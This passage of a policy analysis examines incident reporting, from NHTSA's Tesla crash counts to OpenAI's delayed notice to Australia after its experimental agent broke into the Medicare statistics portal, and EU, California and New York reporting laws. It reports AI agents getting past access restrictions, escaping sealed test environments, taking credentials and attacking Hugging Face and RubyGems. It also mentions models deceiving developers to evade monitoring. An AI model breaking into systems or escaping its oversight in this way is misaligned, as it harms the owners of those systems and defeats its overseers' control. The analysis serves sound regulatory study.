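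When NHTSA began a deeper engineering analysis in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes then under review. The opening summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), shows how much NHTSA depends on companies in such cases. The agency learned of seven of the nine crashes from reports under the order, two from Tesla directly and none from owners' complaints.

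Owners' complaints are more useful to NHTSA when drivers can see the fault themselves. A driver notices when a car runs a red light, but may not realise that glare is blocking its cameras' view. When the traffic-violation case began, NHTSA had 62 complaints about Full Self-Driving and only 14 reports under the order.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies

By August 2025 Tesla accounted for 2,308 of the more than 2,600 driver-assistance crashes reported since 2021, according to heise's *US authority investigates*. Tesla also has the largest fleet of such cars in the United States, as NHTSA has pointed out, so these totals do not show that its system is more dangerous than its rivals'. A fair comparison would at least divide crashes by the distance driven with the system on, which the companies know but crash reports do not include.

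Even with that figure, the comparison could mislead, because companies differ in how many of their crashes they detect. A car that sends its maker a signal after every bump will produce more reports than one whose maker waits for a complaint. Roughly,

expected reports = *m* × *a* × *s* × *r*,

where *m* is the distance driven with the system on, *a* the true rate of reportable crashes, *s* the share that the company detects, and *r* the share of those that it reports. In the invented example below, two companies each drive 100 million miles and report everything they detect.

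| | Company A | Company B | Company B with better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of crashes | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share detected | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| Reports to NHTSA | 95 | 60 | 180 |

Company B has twice as many crashes as Company A but reports about a third fewer. If B then improves its detection, its reports triple even though its cars are no more dangerous. A regulator or newspaper that ranks companies by their reports would reward B for poor detection and punish it for improving. This incentive also weakens the reporting trigger, because the order does not oblige companies to collect the data that would give them notice of a crash.

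There is good evidence that the problem affects Tesla's figures. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system in April 2024, it found that the company largely received crash data only when an airbag or similar safety device had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States. The car also needed a working antenna and a mobile signal to send the data. In the low-visibility case, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thought these could have led to under-reporting. The agency has no measurement of the effect and no comparable figures for other manufacturers.

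Differences in the rules distort the counts further, because robotaxi companies must report minor scrapes that makers of driver-assistance systems don't have to. NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes put a system in the wrong category, and it is still working with them to correct the data.

NHTSA could estimate a company's detection rate by comparing the company's reports with crashes found another way. If police records contained 50 reportable crashes of the company's cars and the company had reported 30 of them, it would be detecting and reporting about 60%. The comparison is fairly easy for robotaxis, which drive themselves nearly all the time. For driver assistance, NHTSA would first have to know whether the system was on in each of the 50 crashes, which would usually require the company's logs.

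## OpenAI's late notice to Australia of a breach by its agent

NHTSA could not tell from Tesla's late crash reports how long the company had known about the crashes. The dates are much clearer for a late notice to the Australian government from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. On 19 June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a government website that publishes health statistics. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a many-step task without a person directing each step.) OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September.

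On 23 November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The dates and times below are Australian and come from a timeline of those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), unless the text names another source.

### The breach and the review that found it

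The website is the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

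At around 4 to 5am on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. It got past the portal's restrictions, read internal files and statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI said it had not authorised this, in a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The statement also described activity at three other federal and state bodies, which seems to have been less serious.

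Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach at the time, and OpenAI looked for it only after a larger incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open-source AI models, during a campaign that lasted four and a half days, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Outside investigators later studied the logs (discussed below), and OpenAI began searching its records of earlier training and evaluation for other victims.

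OpenAI had about 50 petabytes of data from billions of runs to search, so it used AI models to flag suspicious material for people to examine. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that this took around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day. By early October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The review went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

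OpenAI therefore found the Australian breach because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an attack on its own systems. If Hugging Face had missed that attack, as Services Australia missed the one on its systems, OpenAI might have had no reason to start the review that summer.

### Counting the delay

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Detection |
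| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | Reporting |
| Email to Services Australia's confirming the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Recognition, within the agency |
| Confirmation to senior offices' hearing of it | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Recognition, at senior level |

Detection accounted for 59% of the 92-day delay, reporting for 32% and the government's own handling for 10%. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but someone may have noticed it earlier, in which case detection took less than 54 days and reporting more than 29. OpenAI said it discovered the breach in mid-August, so the figures are probably about right.

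Some accounts, including Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement in New York, date the breach to 18 June rather than 19 June, almost certainly because of time zones. 4am on 19 June in Canberra was 2pm on 18 June in New York and 11am in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September in Canberra, which was still 9 September in California. The breach and the email are 83 days apart by either country's dates, but using the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email gives 84.

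OpenAI sent the email to Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. In it, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", the usual term for a flaw that an outside researcher has found, but also explained that one of its models had used the flaw to read files. The agency's staff found the email at 2.12pm the next day, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during what they called a daily sweep of the inbox. A sweep at the same time every day should have caught it on the first afternoon, so either someone missed it or the sweeps were irregular.

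After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the agency began checking whether the flaw was real. On Tuesday it confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Both sides contributed to the delay. OpenAI could have avoided the inbox by calling the coordinator, but it had no part in the four days the government took to pass on news of a breach it had confirmed.

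Once senior officials knew of the breach, they worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready. Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time, five days after his office heard about it. A firm can influence when the public learns of an incident even after it has told the government.

### Shared ignorance until August, withheld knowledge afterwards

A duty to report would have made no difference before OpenAI's review found the breach, because neither side knew about it. But OpenAI had held the evidence since June without examining it, whereas Services Australia could have learned of the breach only from traces on its own server.

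Faster detection would have saved more time than faster reporting. If OpenAI had noticed the breach on the day it happened and still taken 29 days to send an email, the government would have heard on 18 July, 54 days earlier than it did. If OpenAI had taken as long as it did to notice but then met a three-day reporting deadline, the government would have heard on 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

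OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff at once. These measures matter more for an internal model because it has no outside users to report problems. The agency whose server the model entered could have reported the intrusion, but it had not noticed it.

From mid-August, OpenAI knew of a weakness in the government's own server that the government did not know about, which was also unusual. Services Australia found that the flaw still existed in September, so this gap in knowledge lasted at least 29 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Its simplicity was a reason to notify the government quickly, since a criminal could have found the same opening.

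An earlier warning would likely have brought earlier action. Services Australia was already strengthening its systems on 14 September, the first working day after it read the email and a day before it confirmed the flaw. Japan's nuclear regulator, by contrast, had the Jogan tsunami estimate for 18 months and ordered nothing, though repairing a server is much easier than building a seawall, and Services Australia did not have to give orders to a powerful company. With notice in mid-August, the agency would probably have closed the flaw about four weeks sooner, but it could not have prevented the breach, which was by then two months old.

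On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's work. It is not publicly known whether Altman had heard about the breach by then. If he had, he passed up an easy chance to tell the government. If not, OpenAI had the same problem as Cruise, whose staff briefed officials without knowing what their colleagues knew.

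### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

Kwon appeared before the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. He said the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI had still been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary notices. Kwon conceded that the company should have consulted more people about how to do that well.

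The defence that OpenAI was waiting for facts is weaker because the resulting notice was unreliable. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its statement of 28 September, it said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, from Services Australia. The company may have found more evidence in between, or its teams may have used the word "credentials" differently. Either way, OpenAI still had no settled account after a month of analysis, and Services Australia had to assess the danger using a reassurance that OpenAI later withdrew.

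OpenAI also could not have established all the facts alone. Its agents had retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey results from the Victorian health department. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depended on the department's policies. The department knows its own policies, so calling it would have been quicker than studying OpenAI's logs further. When a firm and the government each hold part of the evidence, a rule that lets the firm wait until it is sure may delay the exchange of information it needs to become sure.

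Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its way of notifying the government was "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also promised the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

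Singapore also took up the issue, although nobody has reported a comparable breach there. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, its coordinating minister for national security, said Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, replied that the company contacts those affected as soon as it is "confident that we've identified something". He did not commit to a deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He agreed that OpenAI should have been much quicker in the Australian case and said governments should set their own deadlines.

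Kwon's and Lehane's promises differ slightly. Kwon spoke of giving notice before the company fully understands what happened, while Lehane spoke of giving it once the company is confident. The two are compatible if OpenAI needs to be confident only that something happened. But OpenAI alone would judge whether it was confident, and its doubts could be sincere, as TEPCO's managers' doubts about their tsunami estimate were.

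Lehane added that some governments want a thorough analysis, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". This is probably true, but a government can ask for both in sequence. Cyprus already requires an early warning of ordinary cyber incidents within six hours and a fuller notice within 72, Cyprus Mail reports. A similar two-stage rule would have required OpenAI to send a few lines in August and still given it time to investigate before the second notice.

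The News International reports that in the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. This suggests the company can report faster, but it was already under intense scrutiny in Australia, so one quick notice is weak evidence of how it will behave later or in countries where it is watched less closely.

### What the government could verify

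Services Australia could test for the flaw, search its server for traces of the agent and check whether the portal held personal records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese's first statement that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". In November he described the consequences for privacy as minor. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its model accessed patient records. The government did not have to rely entirely on the company for this, because the Australian Signals Directorate was helping with a forensic investigation of the government's own systems.

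The government had much less evidence about OpenAI's conduct. It could not establish from its own server when the company first noticed the breach, what else the agent had tried, or which other Australian sites OpenAI's models had entered. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that when Albanese made his announcement, investigators had not yet confirmed whether the agent had accessed three other government websites. OpenAI's September email had offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but the company would select that material, as with any other submission.

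Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it reported an embarrassing incident it could probably have kept secret. But the government also has reason not to be much reassured by other developers' silence, because if Services Australia missed this intrusion, it may have missed others.

Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that it had searched for unauthorised activity by its models on Australian government systems and found none. The News International reports that the search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company's statement that it searched and found nothing gives the government more information than silence would, because the company risks being caught if it lies. But the statement's value depends on how good the search was, and Australia had no obvious way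 to test that.

OpenAI also knew far more about how common such incidents were. Services Australia had an email about one server. Only OpenAI could see that its agents had caused incidents at more than 100 organisations, or work out how often this happened across billions of runs. An official who had read only the email could reasonably have treated the incident as a routine repair, but the wider pattern was a reason for other agencies to check their systems immediately.

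### Is reporting now mandatory?

Australia announced an urgent review on 24 September, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered what AI companies should have to report, at what threshold and through which channels, and whether existing penalties were sufficient. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot see what the investigators learned independently of OpenAI.

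Press reports differed on what the government had accepted. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", and CNA reported that Australia would require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the published text of recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), says that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no new duty and sets no start date.

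Under the published wording, the government committed to consider mandatory reporting. Ministers went further. Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would include the mandatory rules. In December 2026, then, AI companies had no new duty to report such incidents in Australia. The government could still truthfully say that it had carried out recommendation 3 even if parliament never passed the law.

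The government has said it will consider six obligations for AI companies, including notifying it rapidly of incidents, allowing independent evaluation of their models, and maintaining security controls throughout development. The security controls could address the detection lag if they included monitoring of internal training. A reporting deadline would not shorten that lag if it began only when the company discovered an incident.

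Under Recommendation 4, the government would explore ways to encourage prompt reports, including reports of near misses. One example is legal protection for what companies disclose, modelled on existing limits on how agencies may use information about cyber incidents. Under Recommendation 8, by contrast, officials would consider a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

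The offence could affect how hard companies search for breaches. OpenAI's review was voluntary and expensive, and it produced evidence against the company. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a firm facing heavy liability for what it finds may prefer to search less. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by counting a thorough search as one of the reasonable steps, so that a developer that never examined its logs would be in a worse legal position than one that examined them and reported what it found.

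The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued for criminal liability because AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The low chance of discovery strengthens his point. If the government would discover only one in 50 hidden breaches, a fine would have to be more than 50 times what the company gains from silence to deter a purely self-interested firm. The fine could be smaller if the government could detect more breaches itself. The review recommends stronger cyber defences and asks Australia's AI Safety Institute to consider what capacity it needs to evaluate AI models.

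## Incident-reporting duties for AI developers in Europe and the United States

By December 2026 the European Union and California required AI companies to report incidents, and New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Australia was still considering such a requirement. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

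The European and American laws give a developer at most 15 days to make a first report. OpenAI took about twice that long to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after it had a record of it. The deadlines start only after the developer has noticed an incident and decided that it is serious enough to report. Several incidents that came to light in 2026 may have fallen below the legal thresholds.

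### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act requires incident reports from developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, requires them to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for these models. A code of practice sets exact deadlines, and developers may sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

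California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Kwon and Casper compared the statutes in January 2026 and found the provisions on internal use nearly identical. The table follows their account of the states' deadlines and of what developers must report about internal use.

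| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting trigger | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident", defined below | A "critical safety incident" |
| Who judges whether it is met | The developer | The developer | The developer |
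| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal deployment | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life; a general description of safety procedures; detailed model reports only for models on the market | Confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; a note in each incident report on whether it involved internal use | The same as California |
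| Maximum penalty | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as the governor announced in December 2025 |

Under the code, a developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm. It then sends updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Cyprus's rule for cyber incidents has similar stages.

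For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest of these would risk a fine of only 0.2% of a year's revenue by hiding one incident. If someone found out, bad publicity would probably cost the company more than the fine.

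The recipients listed in the table do not include the organisation whose system a model has entered. California's officials may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Kwon and Casper. A foreign victim such as Services Australia would still depend on the developer or an official choosing to notify it.

### Which incidents count

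Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
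- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

An agent that breaks into a server and copies some files has injured nobody and is unlikely to have caused close to $1 billion in damage. The developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer. It is debatable whether an agent that leaves its test environment through a software flaw has deceived anyone. Even if it has, the developer could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. A company could therefore have had several of 2026's breaches without having to report any of them to California.

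NHTSA's order on automated cars avoids most of this argument, because anyone can see whether an airbag opened or a tow truck came. AI incidents have fewer such markers, but a law could, for example, require a report whenever a model enters a computer system that its developer had no permission to use, whether or not it did any harm.

The EU's threshold is lower than California's but less clear. The AI Act leaves some doubt about how severe an incident must be to require reporting, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* pointed out in September 2026. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on "serious incidents" concerns a separate duty. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the guidance covers high-risk AI systems, whose providers report to national authorities.

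The Commission published a standard incident-reporting form for developers of general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, with fields that match the code's requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. This makes reporting slightly less risky for companies, although a report could still lead to awkward questions.

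OpenAI's conduct suggests how a developer may interpret the threshold. The company told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It did not formally report another incident in May 2026, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside security researchers revealed that incident on 11 September and said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no official report. OpenAI had also not reported its agents' use of a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum.

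Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, since the attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents. But OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. If OpenAI is right, the RubyGems incident may not have been serious in the legal sense. The AI Office would need OpenAI's logs to check, and it was less likely to ask for them without a report.

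Early that September, the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed more cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal procedure for reporting incidents faster.

### The AI Office's questions in 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the Act against these developers until 2 August 2026. It had about 140 staff earlier that year, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said at the time that from August companies would have to answer the office's requests for information and give it access to models where necessary.

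The AI Office already knew about some incidents by then. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' hacking before it became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). For OpenAI, they must have meant before its role became public, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The officials expected more information from both companies and said they would consider whether to follow up formally.

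The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself or order a developer to take specific measures.

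On 9 October the AI Office's panel of independent scientific advisers held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen told the panel about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. The experts were concerned that many incidents might go unreported.

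Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of the new law. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* adds that it is not publicly known whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions.

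These may have been the August requests rather than new ones. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models, which the August letters also covered. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. That question is relevant to the summer's incidents, but it concerns a developer's general precautions, so a company could answer it fully without listing any escapes.

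On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions specifically about incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many incidents the companies had had, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. The companies had answered an earlier request, and the office was still analysing their replies.

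If those were the AI Office's first formal questions about incidents, they came 14 weeks after officials said they knew about the hacking. Both companies had come forward by July, so their silence cannot explain the delay. The Commission may have waited partly because it was receiving further information informally, which it later found inadequate. The AI Office also had a small staff and was asking more than 30 companies about copyright at the same time.

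### Why reports do not add up to an overall picture

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the AI Office needed to ask because the incident reports it receives do not give it an overall picture, and it has learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies, not only OpenAI and Anthropic, are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

Stricter deadlines would not help with the cases she described last. A clearer reporting threshold or a larger fine might help if the company knows about an incident and stays silent. Even complete incident reports may not let the AI Office see a trend, because each describes one event and comes from one firm. The way four incidents became public suggests that all of these problems were present in 2026.

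| Incident | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had identified its agents |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July after a search of its records |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems | May | Outside researchers published their findings on 11 September |
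| An incident at Google | May | Google confirmed it in September after a press report |

Only Anthropic, among these developers, published an incident before an outsider drew attention to it, but according to Hardwareluxx it apparently began its search because of what had happened at Hugging Face. It reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs in which Claude models were supposed to stay inside sealed test environments. In three cases a configuration error had left a connection to the internet, and the models got into other organisations' live systems. They used weak passwords or entry points that required no login, which took no unusual hacking skill. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty evaluations back to April, which implies that detection took up to three or four months.

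Google confirmed its incident at least three months after it occurred, so the public depended on journalists to learn of it. The delay does not show when Google found out or what it told regulators privately.

Anthropic found three breaches in its search of 140,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer carrying out a million similar runs a year would expect about 21 breaches. A regulator that received three incident reports without the number of runs could not make this estimate, which matters for judging how urgent the problem is. It would also need to know how many of the runs had the configuration error, because the risk in a properly sealed environment could be far lower.

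The AI Office's November questions, as Virkkunen described them, covered the number of incidents but not the number of runs, so the answers could mislead in the same way as NHTSA's crash counts. OpenAI notified far more organisations than the three in Anthropic's July announcement, but it had also searched far more runs, so the totals are very weak evidence of which company's models behave better.

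### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The incidents at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered all began in tests. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the AI Office had any right to demand information about them.

The text of the EU AI Act gives good grounds for arguing that developers need not report incidents involving unreleased models. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. If an unreleased model does not meet the definition, its developer has no duty under Article 55 to report incidents involving it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry,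 told Euronews that legislators had never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the developer putting it into service.

A Commission official who spoke to Euronews anonymously accepted part of this argument, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the law would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

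The Act itself also gives the Commission some arguments. Hardwareluxx notes that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agent reached the open internet, though the drafters probably had deliberate trials in mind. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its use. The code of practice likewise covers a model's whole life, but it applies only to models already within the scope of the Act, as Kwon and Casper point out, so a developer's signature on the code cannot settle whether the Act applies.

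Kwon and Casper suggest another way the Act could cover models that a company uses internally. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its preamble treats a model as if it were on the market when a developer builds it into such a system. On this reading, the Act would probably cover an unreleased model that writes a company's software every day, but probably not one that exists only for an experiment. The Commission's case therefore depends on facts about each model that only the developer can easily supply.

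The lawyers' reading seems better where a developer has never released a model or put it to practical use. For models already on the market, the Commission's position is much stronger, because further testing does not undo the release. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. No court had ruled on the question when they wrote in October.

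The Commission official's test may be legally correct, but it has a practical weakness. Two models could find the same hole in their test environment, and one could reach a company in Paris while a firewall stopped the other. The models and the developers' mistakes would be equally worrying, but the Act would apply only to the first case. The AI Office would therefore learn little about near misses, which could warn it that a more damaging escape was likely.

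So far, companies have kept sharing information despite the dispute. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, and the companies answered the AI Office's first request. The dispute would matter more if a developer with less to gain from good relations with regulators refused to answer a request and challenged it in court.

### Jurisdiction that depends on undisclosed facts

Kwon and Casper describe a broader version of the same difficulty. A regulator normally first establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels the company to disclose information, assesses whether the company has complied, and enforces the rules if it has not. When a company uses an AI model only internally, jurisdiction may depend on how much computing power went into training the model, what it can do, how staff use it and whether that use counts as deployment. The regulator needs these facts to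 establish jurisdiction, but it cannot compel the company to disclose them until it has jurisdiction.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. An investment firm could train such a model for its own trading and research without selling any AI product. With no customers to complain and no outside researchers testing the model, state officials would have no particular reason to suspect that the law applied to the firm. If they asked, the firm could deny being a frontier developer, and they would need its training records to prove otherwise.

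*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* best illustrates this asymmetry with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Neither state has such strong powers, but officials would still have to know which company to ask. The bill would also prohibit a developer that had not cooperated from releasing its model, but this would barely deter a company that never intended to release it. Kwon and Casper conclude that such a company could break the law for years unless an employee spoke out or the company eventually released the model.

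New York addresses part of the problem by requiring large frontier developers to register. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, they must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. Registration opened in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). California has no register, so its officials have to work out which companies the state's law covers.

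This difference hardly matters for well-known developers such as OpenAI, which regulators can identify without a register. It matters more for a company like the investment firm in the example. That firm could still fail to register, and New York might not notice. But if a former employee or a leaked document later revealed the model, the state could act on the missing registration without having to show that an incident had occurred or that the firm had lied in answer to a question.

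New York's registration requirement identifies developers but not the models they use internally. California has an advantage because SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the RAISE Act has no equivalent provision. SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously within the company and to update them monthly on its investigation. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who noticed something strange might not qualify.

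Both states receive quarterly summaries about internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that developers send their conclusions without the underlying test data, and that neither state has a way to check them. They also note that each law requires developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word, and that developers set their own criteria for which model changes are large enough to disclose.

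These gaps could combine. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February with more training, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be considerably more capable. If the developer judges each change to be minor, it need not disclose any of them, and the next quarterly summary may describe a system that has already changed again. This is a faster version of the problem Sappington and Stiglitz described, in which a regulator's information is out of date when it arrives.

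The AI Office would know even less about a model that a company keeps for internal use. Under the code, developers write detailed reports on a model's capabilities and test results when they place it on the market. For an internal model, the AI Office receives mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of any serious incidents. It would learn about failures the developer had noticed and considered serious, but have no record of normal operation to compare them with.

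### The United States without a federal reporting law

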